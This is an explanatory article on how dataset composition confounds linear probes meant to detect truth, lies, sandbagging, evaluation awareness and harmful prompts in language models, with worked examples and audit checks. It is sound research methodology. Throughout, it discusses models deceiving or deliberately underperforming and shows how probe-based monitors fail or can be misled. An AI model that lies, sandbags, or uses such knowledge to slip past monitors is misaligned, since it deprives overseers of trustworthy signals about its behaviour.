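# Confounding from dataset composition in linear probes for truth, intent and deception

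## What a linear probe is and how its dataset can mislead it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's internal activity as the model processes that text. Researchers train probes to find out whether this activity indicates that a statement is false, that the model's own answer is a lie, or that someone is testing the model. This matters for AI safety because a model can write something false while its internal activity still encodes the right answer. A probe that picked up this mismatch would detect the lie without relying on the model to report it.

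A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model has a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer uses and adds to. In Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, an activation has 5,120 numbers, so it is a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. Anyone who runs an open model can record these numbers exactly.

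Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, describe the usual way to build a probe, which is to collect labeled texts and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the model's activations on those texts. The label stands for the target concept, the property the probe is supposed to detect. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran LLaMA-2 models on simple true and false statements, such as which city lies in which country or what a Spanish word means. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they used the layer-15 activation at the closing punctuation mark. They had earlier swapped activations between prompts, and the results suggested that the model gathers information about the whole statement there.

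Two common kinds of probe score an activation x by the projection w·x, where w is a direction in activation space. Logistic regression searches for the w, plus a constant, that best predicts the labels of the training examples. The difference-of-means probe computes w directly by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples: w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression can therefore find a better separating direction when the difference of means separates the classes poorly. Marks and Tegmark give a reason to prefer the difference of means anyway. If another feature varies in the data independently of truth, and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid the interference. The difference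 of means doesn't tilt, because a feature equally common in both classes cancels in the subtraction.

That last condition needs particular attention because subtracting averages keeps every difference between the two classes, including unintended ones. It removes only what the classes have in common, which is why *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends paired examples.

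A common metric for probes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negatives above positives. When the examples come from several sources, AUROC also depends on which pairs are compared. Pooled AUROC uses all pairs, including those that span two sources, while within-source AUROC uses only pairs from the same source.

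Researchers often draw conclusions about a model from a good probe score. In a typical case, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier by Lennart Bürger and colleagues distinguished true statements from lies with 94% accuracy using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model extracts truth information in its early to middle layers. That may well be right, but in *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) objects to this kind of inference in general, arguing that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning because simple features of the input may account for part of it, sometimes most of it.

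### When the label comes with something else

Suppose a researcher wants to train a probe to detect lies. To collect lies, the researcher writes "be deceptive" in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), asks some questions, and records the model's false answers. For the honest half of the data, the researcher asks the same questions under an ordinary system prompt. A probe trained on this data separates the two halves very well. But a model draws on earlier text when it processes later text, so the activations on the answers can carry traces of the system prompt. A probe that detects the words "be deceptive" rather than lying would score just as well.

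A source is where a group of examples came from, such as a dataset, template, system prompt, persona or generating model. A confounder is a property that correlates with the label in the probing data and affects the activations, but is not the target concept. The source is often a confounder, but other properties can be too. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a probe for likely text would look like a truth probe on that data. A label is source-nested if it never varies within a source. The lie detector above has a source-nested label because all the lies come from one source and all the honest answers from the other, so there are no honest answers after a deceptive prompt to compare with the lies.

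Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. They note that the system prompt alone perfectly predicts the truth label in such data, and that several earlier lie probes were trained on data with the same defect. So they also placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. With this change, on Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and that of a probe that uses the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

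The system prompt cannot be the whole explanation. If a probe tracked only the system prompt, it would score 0.5 when all the answers shared one prompt, because it would have nothing to rank them by. A score of 0.33 means that something is pushing the ranking in the wrong direction. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect two further confounders, which are how likely an answer is and whether it obeys the prompt. Under a flat-earther prompt, the true answer is both less likely and disobedient.

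With a source-nested label, the data alone cannot establish what the probe detects. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy. A probe for the benchmark necessarily did the same, because both labels group the problems identically. Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted from the activations whatever a linear regression could predict from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy dropped to 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%, and they conclude that the separation was entirely due to format. That conclusion is too strong. When label and source coincide, removing the source also removes the label, so the probe would have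 dropped to chance even if the model represented deduction well. Neither accuracy is evidence about whether the model represents reasoning types.

### A worked example with two directions

A dataset can also be partly confounded, with label and source going together in most examples but not all. A small model of this case shows what goes wrong and by how much.

Let the activation be

x = a·y·u + b·s·v + noise

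Here y is the concept label and s is the source, each 0 or 1. The directions u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 in every direction. With a = 1 and b = 3, the concept moves the activation by 1 along u, and the source moves it by 3 along v. The source could plausibly have the larger effect, because a different template or system prompt changes a lot of text. Half of the examples are positive. Source 1 supplies 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives.

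The positives have the average u + 3 × 0.9·v = u + 2.7v, and the negatives have 3 × 0.1·v = 0.3v. The difference-of-means probe is therefore

w = u + 2.4v

and it weights the source more than twice as heavily as the concept it is named after. In general the weight on v is b times the gap between the two shares, here 3 × (0.9 − 0.1). With b = 3, a gap of one third is enough to put the source level with the concept. A dataset in which source 1 supplies 67% of the positives and 33% of the negatives looks fairly well mixed, and it already does that.

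The AUROC is computed from the projection of x onto w, which gives a score of y + 2.4 × 3·s = y + 7.2s, plus noise with standard deviation √(1 + 2.4²) = 2.6. The difference between two scores has noise with standard deviation 2.6 × √2 ≈ 3.68. If the positive example's mean score is m higher than the negative example's, the positive example scores higher with probability Φ(m / 3.68), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The remaining step is to list the possible pairs.

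| Positive from | Negative from | Average lead m | Chance that the positive scores higher | Share of pairs | Share if the link is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| source 1 | source 0 | 8.2 | 0.987 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| same source | same source | 1 | 0.607 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| source 0 | source 1 | −6.2 | 0.046 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.81 × 0.987 + 0.18 × 0.607 + 0.01 × 0.046 ≈ 0.91, which most people would consider good. The within-source AUROC is the middle row alone, about 0.61. If only the mix of examples changes, so that source 1 supplies 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives, the same probe on the same model has a pooled AUROC of 0.01 × 0.987 + 0.18 × 0.607 + 0.81 × 0.046 ≈ 0.16.

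A probe on u alone would be unaffected by the mix. Its score is y plus noise with standard deviation 1, so its AUROC is Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76 in all three settings. The table below compares it with some alternatives.

| Probe | Pooled | Within-source | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (concept only) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| v (source only) | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| u + 2.4v (difference of means) | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
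| u + 1.33v (with covariance correction) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The last row uses a refinement that Marks and Tegmark describe for test data of the same kind as the training data. It divides each component of the difference by the variance within a class. That variance is 1 along u. Along v it is 1 + 9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.81, because each class mixes two sources, so the component along v falls from 2.4 to 2.4 / 1.81 ≈ 1.33. Logistic regression gives a similar direction, with somewhat more weight on v than on u. The refined probe is a better classifier and its direction is slightly closer to the concept's, but its accuracy still collapses when the correlation is reversed.

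Ranking the examples by source tag alone, without the activations, gets 81% of the pairs right and ties on another 18%. This gives an AUROC of 0.90, almost the same as the probe's 0.91.

In this example u and v are known, and later sections use principal components and mixed models to remove the v part. If the label were source-nested, with source 1 supplying all of the positives and none of the negatives, the class difference would be the single vector u + 3v, and no calculation on the data could split it into a concept part and a source part.

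### Why held-out data does not reveal the fault

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to train on some of the examples and report the score on the rest. This catches a probe that has merely memorised its training examples, but u + 2.4v has not memorised anything. The held-out examples come from the same two sources in the same proportions, so the shares 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 hold there too, and the probe again scores 0.91. Because u scores only 0.76, anyone who chooses between the two by held-out score will pick the confounded probe. Training on more data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

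Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this on difference-of-means probes for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of being tested. Noël paired each of six ways to announce an evaluation with each of six ways to suggest ordinary use, and wrapped the same task text in each of the 36 pairs. Directions from the same wording but separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, so all 36 would have passed a split-half check. Directions from different wordings had a cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

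Noël also estimated how reliably such a score ranks four models by size of effect, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With one wording and one set of tasks, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. The exact figures are tentative because they come from only four models of one family, but the estimated gain from adding wordings is much larger than the gain from adding tasks.

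Deception probes show a similar dependence. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6% of the variance in probe performance to the choice of instruction pair, the honest and deceptive instructions used to produce the two classes. They take this as a sign that deception comes in several kinds, each needing its own probe. The result would also be expected if each probe relied heavily on the wording of its own instruction pair, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

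High-dimensional activations make it easier for a dataset to mislead a probe. Suppose two sources differ by 0.05 standard deviations in each coordinate of the activation, with independent noise. A single coordinate then tells them apart with an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance. But the coordinates are perpendicular, so over 5,120 of them the differences combine to a distance of 0.05 × √5120 ≈ 3.6 standard deviations, and a probe along the line between the sources reaches an AUROC of 0.99. This figure is only an illustration, because real coordinates are not independent, but sources differ in vocabulary, length, punctuation and layout, and a linear probe can combine all of these differences.

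A second, cruder problem is that a linear classifier with fewer training examples than dimensions can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones. Sahoo and colleagues had 750 examples in 5,120 dimensions. Testing on held-out data catches this problem but not a real difference between sources, so Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for tests on data that departs from the training distribution.

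Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a confounder even when the concept's own features separate the two classes perfectly. The proof assumes that the classifier maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. (Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights tends towards that solution on separable data.) If the confounding features also predict the correct class on those nearest examples, putting some weight on them widens the margin, so the trained classifier uses them. The extra weight doesn't improve accuracy, which was already 100%.

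### Decoded, represented, used

Saying that a probe works can lead to three different claims about a model, which people conflate. The first is that the label can be decoded, meaning that some linear function of the activations predicts it on this data. The second is that the model represents the concept, meaning that something in its activations stands for truth or deceit regardless of the template or prompt. The third is that the model uses the concept, meaning that its output depends on that representation.

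Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to illustrate the difference between decoding a property from a model's activations and showing that the model represents it. If activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier state encoding something else could cause both the activations and the refusal.

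If a = 0 in the worked example, the activations contain no trace of the concept. The difference-of-means probe becomes 2.4v, which detects only the source, but its pooled AUROC is still 0.89, compared with 0.91 when the concept is present. The label is decodable in both cases, and a researcher who sees only the pooled score has just a 0.02 difference to distinguish them.

Researchers disagree about how much "represents" should require. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing senses of the word into three levels: an internal state carries information about something, carries it in a form the system could use, or carries information the system does use. The paper places linear decoding at the middle level, on the assumption that later layers could also extract what a linear readout can. Even the most permissive level requires that the statistical dependence not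 be spurious, so a probe that relies on differences between its data sources fails to meet any of the three. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* requires more: the activations carry the information, the model uses it for its task, and the activations can be wrong, so that the model goes on to treat a noun, for example, as a verb. Harding's account makes use part of representation, but separating the two is more practical for probes because different experiments test them. Varying the sources tests whether a probe follows the concept, while testing whether the model uses the concept requires intervening on the activations.

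A network can contain information it doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every sentence in the data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Their probes (small neural networks, not linear probes) still recovered tense from the sentence vectors with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy was nearer 60%.

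*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into about 16,000 features and ranked them in two ways, by their weight in a truth probe and by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 of each list had 12 features in common. Deleting features that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. On held-out statements the gap was narrower, 12% against 8.5%, so the features that ranked highly only for the probe do have some effect on the answers. Still, most of the features this probe reads are not the ones the answer mainly depends on, and the probe's accuracy did not reveal this.

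## Checking what the labels travel with

A researcher can find much of this confounding before relying on a probe. The five checks below need the probing data, a record of where each example came from and, for the last one, a copy of the model with random weights. Checks 1 to 3 use the dataset and the activations to show whether a shortcut is available. Checks 4 and 5 test the probe itself and give evidence on whether it uses the shortcut.

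The table applies them to the worked example above, where source 1 supplied 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. It compares the confounded probe with a probe on the concept direction alone.

| Check | Confounded probe, u + 2.4v | Concept probe, u |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Share of the uncertainty about the label that the source removes | 53% | 53% |
| 2. AUROC for the label without activations (here, from the source tag) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
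| 3. AUROC for the source from the activations, among examples with the same label | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 4. AUROC for the source from the probe's score, among examples with the same label | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 5. AUROC on labels shuffled within each source (real labels in brackets) | 0.89 (0.91) | 0.67 (0.76) |

Only check 4 clearly distinguishes the two probes, but the others show where to look for confounds and which comparisons the data can support.

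### Tabulate the label against the source

The audit starts by counting the positives and negatives from each source. If no source contains both labels, the label is source-nested and only new data will help, so the audit can stop. If some sources contain both labels, only those sources allow a fair comparison. If positives make up the same share of every source, the recorded source cannot be the confounder, though an unrecorded variable still could be.

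Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, show how much this count can reveal. They used 5,814 scans of mouse skulls from 23 studies to train one neural network to tell mutants from controls and another to name the mutation. Both were right about 85% of the time on held-out scans. But each of the 16 mutation labels appeared in only one study, and 78% of the controls came from four studies that contained no mutants.

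Confounding can be measured as a reduction in entropy, the uncertainty about a label in bits. An even split between mutants and controls has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing which study a scan came from cuts this to 0.41 bits, a reduction of 59%, so the mouse data are slightly more confounded than the worked example. Schuler and Schuler then built a classifier that received only the name of the study. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.874, compared with 0.872 for the network that received the scans.

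In 18 of its 20 mistakes, the mutation network confused labels from the same study and the same strain of mouse. It often confused related genes, as a system that had learned skull shape might, but laboratories also tend to study related genes together. Plausible mistakes are therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned the intended feature. Similarly, a deception probe that confuses flattery with white lies could be responding to the style of whoever wrote both sets of prompts.

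The count should cover every recorded property, including template, system prompt, generating model, language and length. In one group of mice from the same study and strain, the number of copies of the mutated gene still separated the labels almost completely.

### Predict the label from the text alone

The next check is to train a simple classifier on the text alone, without the activations. If it predicts the label about as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the activations contain anything beyond surface features of the text. For a fair comparison, the classifier should have the same training and test examples as the probe, and all the text that the model processed. In the persona data of von Klinski and colleagues, the system prompt alone predicted the label, so a classifier that received only the answers would miss the main confounder.

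One text classifier is not enough, because different datasets have different faults. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examined ten collections of scientific writing used to test detectors of machine-written text. In one of them, the human-written abstracts still had the line breaks from their source files, while the machine-written ones were single blocks of text. Checking for a double space was enough to classify 99% of that collection correctly.

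On three such sets of abstracts, a logistic regression on 27 features that ignore which words appear, such as punctuation and line breaks, had F1 scores (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.951 to 0.997. Word counts did worse, at 0.880 to 0.917. But in the collections GPABench2 and CHEAT, word counts scored above 0.99, while four formatting features were barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.55.

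The clearest case for probes is *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The malicious prompts came from one public dataset and the benign prompts from another, so a prompt's source determined its label. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. Naive Bayes, which treats each word or short word sequence as independent evidence, scored 0.84 to 1.00 on the same task, and mostly above 0.95.

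Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The benign training prompts all came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the share of prompts that the probe flagged as malicious for the largest model in each family, converted from the reported accuracies.

| Model | Malicious training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
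|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Each test set has only one class, so the accuracies depend heavily on the threshold. A probe that labels everything benign is 100% accurate on Dolly and 0% accurate on HarmBench, even if it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. But with ForbiddenQuestions as the malicious training set, the probes for six of the seven models flagged harmless prompts more often than the harmful ones in HarmBench, which a badly placed threshold cannot explain. Grammatical form is one possible reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions,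 while HarmBench and AdvBench mostly contain commands, as Alpaca does, so a probe that detects questions would do well in training and then label most commands benign.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping their form, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as benign. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. This suggests that the probes relied on phrasing, but a probe that called every rephrased prompt benign would show the same rise. Ruling that out requires testing the probes on rephrased versions of the original harmful prompts too.

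When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. So the probes' failure does not show that the models lack a concept of harm. The training data allowed the probes to succeed without using that concept.

### When probes beat the text

On some datasets, probes have a clear advantage over text classifiers. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with the same alarming words in both classes. One prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and tested them only on types of prompt absent from the training data. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. The best text classifier, which counted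 sequences of three to five characters, scored 0.728, and prompt length scored 0.508.

Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The training data probably explain the difference from Tsatsos's results. Alarming words would have predicted the label well in Wang and colleagues' datasets, but they predict it poorly in XSTest, on which Tsatsos trained.

The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors. Without retraining, the four probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640, so the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. They seem to respond partly to actual harm and partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

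McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, removed word cues before training. To build a probe for conversations in which a mistake could do serious damage, they asked GPT-4o to write examples. The first examples relied too much on particular words, so they varied the language, length, tone and style. They also used a word-count classifier to find and discard examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. On six other datasets, their probe for Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916 and far outperformed a text classifier trained on the same data.

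That is good evidence against a simple word shortcut, but GPT-4o labeled both the training and the test examples, so any quirk in how it labels high stakes would help the probe on both.

### What a text baseline can settle

A strong text baseline shows that the probe could have used surface cues, but not that it did, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. In the worked example, the source tag has an AUROC of 0.90. A probe on the concept alone would also reach 0.90 if the concept moved the activation by 1.8 instead of 1. Some surface cues are also evidence of the concept itself. The word "bomb" is evidence that a request may be dangerous, so a word-count classifier that uses it is partly detecting harm.

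Researchers had the same argument about natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise implies a hypothesis. Classifiers given only the hypothesis did surprisingly well, so researchers suspected that full models ignored the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited the context and found that the full models did use it in many cases. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on the partial cue, depending on the task and the data.

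Finding out whether a classifier uses such a cue therefore requires an intervention. Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the line breaks and spacing of machine-written abstracts to match human ones, without changing any words. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the usual machine style. On the three sets with the line-break fault, one public detector's average machine-text score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by 0.20 to 0.27 more under the human formatting than under the control. For another detector, RADAR, the difference was at most 0.02 in either direction. The shortcut was present in the data for both detectors, but only the first responded to it. Researchers can test a probe the same way by editing the suspected cue and recording the activations again.

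A probe may rely on a shortcut in the dataset even if a text baseline performs poorly. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes this problem in inference datasets, where people had treated the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong as free of shortcuts. A classifier given the hypothesis and a single word from the premise solved 15% of those "hard" examples, using a shortcut that the baseline could not detect without the premise.

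Probes have a further advantage over word counts because related words tend to have similar activations. A word-count classifier can learn that "kill" is alarming, but it learns nothing about "strangle" unless that word is also in the training data. A probe trained on "kill" can respond to both. It can therefore beat every text baseline while still only detecting alarming words. McKenzie and colleagues found a mild case of this in their own probe, which classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until they deleted "emergency".

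### Predict the source from the activations

The third check trains another probe to identify the source of each example. It should use only examples with the same label, because otherwise the probe could predict the source from the concept.

If a linear classifier trained on plenty of data cannot identify an example's source, a linear probe for the concept has little information about the source to exploit. This is probably uncommon, because small differences between sources add up over thousands of dimensions. When Wang and colleagues plotted activations along their main directions of variation, prompts from unfamiliar datasets formed their own clusters, and malicious prompts overlapped with their harmless rewrites. Medical models have a similar problem: *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that the internal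 vectors of models for tissue slides cluster more by hospital than by type of tissue.

A high score here doesn't mean the concept probe relies on the source, because the probe may not use the directions that carry it. In the worked example, the source is readable with an AUROC of 0.98, but the probe on u doesn't use the source direction. The cosine similarity between a probe's direction and the source direction gives a rough indication of this reliance. It is 2.4/2.6 ≈ 0.92 for u + 2.4v and zero for u. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes cosines hard to interpret, so the probe's scores are a better guide.

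### Compare groups that share a label

The fourth check compares the concept probe's scores on two groups with the same label but different sources, such as honest answers from two models. If the scores depend only on the concept, and the concept is equally present in both groups, the AUROC between the groups should be about 0.5.

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues used this comparison on detectors for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Their classifiers used text embeddings (vectors that summarize a text) rather than the activations of the model under test. The classifiers detected 89% of the sandbagging answers on data that mixed several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model.

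Model identity is a much better explanation for the drop in the catch rate than a threshold that no longer suits the data, because the classifiers could also tell one model's honest answers from another's with high accuracy, and that comparison involves no deception. Lin and colleagues found a different confounder in a second method, in which a trusted model rates how suspicious an answer is. The ratings correlated at −0.66 with whether the answer was correct, so they partly measured whether it was wrong. The researchers recommend controlling for both correctness and model identity.

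The controls in the mouse data provide the same test. The network misclassified 4% of the controls from mutant-free studies as mutants, but 68% of the controls from studies that also contained mutants. On the nine studies that contributed both kinds of mouse to the test set, its balanced accuracy was only about 0.65 (chance is 0.5). Its AUROC was 0.73 on those studies, compared with 0.93 on the full test set. The 0.73 is not a true within-source AUROC, because it pools nine studies. In the three studies with more than five controls, the AUROC was 0.59, 0.77 and 0.85.

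So the skulls did contain some information about mutation. Schuler and Schuler confirmed this by retraining the network on 924 scans, matched so that study, strain, life stage and sex could not predict the label. The average AUROC was 0.77 to 0.79 when they compared only mice from the same matched group, and 0.63 to 0.65 on studies left out of the training data.

Even a good probe might separate two groups with the same label if they differ in how much of the concept they contain. For example, the lies in one dataset may be blatant and those in another half-hearted. Comparing the result with the within-source AUROC helps. The confounded probe in the worked example separates sources with an AUROC of 0.97 but labels with only 0.61, and differences in degree are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

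### Shuffle the labels and randomize the network

The last check repeats the whole procedure in conditions where it should fail. The usual way to do this with labels goes back to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were concerned that a probe for parts of speech might memorize which words are nouns and which are verbs. To test this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "walk" might be labeled an adjective wherever it occurred. The language model could not have learned these labels beforehand, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself.

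Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, so pure memorization is the best strategy there.

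Selectivity helps detect memorization but offers little protection against confounding, because random labels break the links with both the source and the concept. On fully shuffled labels, both probes in the worked example would have a held-out AUROC of 0.50. The confounded probe's selectivity would then be 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, and the concept probe's only 0.26, so this test would favor the wrong one. High selectivity therefore doesn't establish that a model genuinely encodes a property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats it as a sign that the model does.

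Shuffling the labels within each source is more informative. This preserves the proportion of positives in every source but removes any connection between label and concept within it. If the probe still does almost as well, the source accounts for most of its score. In the worked example, the confounded probe's score falls from 0.91 to 0.89, and the concept probe's falls from 0.76 to 0.67. The concept probe stays above 0.50 because a source with many positives still has a high average level of the concept.

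*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control on probes that predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels within each position lowered the AUROC of all 50 probes, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so position cannot fully explain their performance. The paper also includes a control that assigns the same random label to every activation at a position, which a probe can predict only by recognizing the position.

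Shuffling labels within each source requires sources that contain both labels. If each source has only one label, shuffling changes nothing and the probe gets the same score. For this reason, Schuler and Schuler begin their audit by counting the labels in each source.

The other half of the check replaces the trained model with a copy that has random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) looks for false findings in BERT, an older language model, by comparing probes on the trained network with probes on 20 randomly initialized copies. The title refers to a similar false finding from 2009, when researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and faulty statistics made regions of its brain seem to respond to human emotions.

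Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer of the trained network, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, the test could tell the two apart only at the middle layers. Probes on the random copies can work because a random network still gives different words different vectors. A linear probe can use those differences much as a word-count classifier uses counts, so the random copies are another kind of text baseline.

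Failing this test does not prove that BERT has no representation of sentiment. The p-value is (1 + k)/21, where k is the number of random copies that do at least as well as the trained network. One such copy raises it from 0.048 to 0.095, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The trained network's advantage over the random copies also grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might confirm it.

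A probe that performs better on a trained network than on a random one is using something the network learned in training, but that need not be the target concept. Language models also learn to detect tone, topic, genre and author style, all of which can differ between sources, so a confounded probe may also perform better on the trained network.

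## Testing truth probes on statements of another kind

The checks above work within one dataset. A researcher with several datasets for the same concept can also train a probe on each and test it on all the others. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal cells come from held-out examples of the training dataset, where any shortcut the probe learned still works. The off-diagonal cells measure transfer, which is the relevant evidence for claiming that the probe detects truth in general.

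An off-diagonal AUROC near 0.5 means whatever the probe relies on has little relation to the label in the new data. A value well below 0.5 is more informative because it means the relationship has reversed, as in the last column of the worked example. Averaging a row can hide a reversal, because 0.95 and 0.05 average to 0.5.

Many studies of truth probes report accuracy instead. When half of the test statements are true, a badly placed threshold can make a good probe classify every statement as true, which lowers its accuracy to 50%, but rarely much further. An accuracy of 37% therefore also points to a reversal.

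### A template shared by every dataset

Transfer only gives information about properties that differ between datasets. Suppose a model has no general representation of lying. Lies about geography, science and history each move its activation by 1, along three different perpendicular directions. A researcher obtains every lie with the same role-play template, which moves the activation by 3 along a fourth direction, v. The noise has standard deviation 1, as before.

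The difference-of-means probe for geography is then u + 3v, where u is the geography direction. On the science data, u contributes nothing, but 3v alone gives an AUROC of Φ(9/√20) ≈ 0.98. The first number in each cell of the matrix below is the AUROC on data built this way. The second is the AUROC when the honest answers also follow the role-play template.

| Trained on | Geography | Science | History |
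|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.99 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.50 | 0.98 / 0.50 |
| Science | 0.98 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.50 |
| History | 0.98 / 0.50 | 0.98 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.59 |

Changing the statement template shows that the probe is not a universal lie detector, although the first results suggest that it is. Adding a fourth or even a tenth topic with the same template would not reveal this.

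*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a real matrix of this kind. Nyoma collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 12 facts each from geography, science and history, and trained a linear probe on each topic. Each probe scored 1.000 on all three topics. However, every lie followed a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma concedes that the probes may have learned this difference in prompts.

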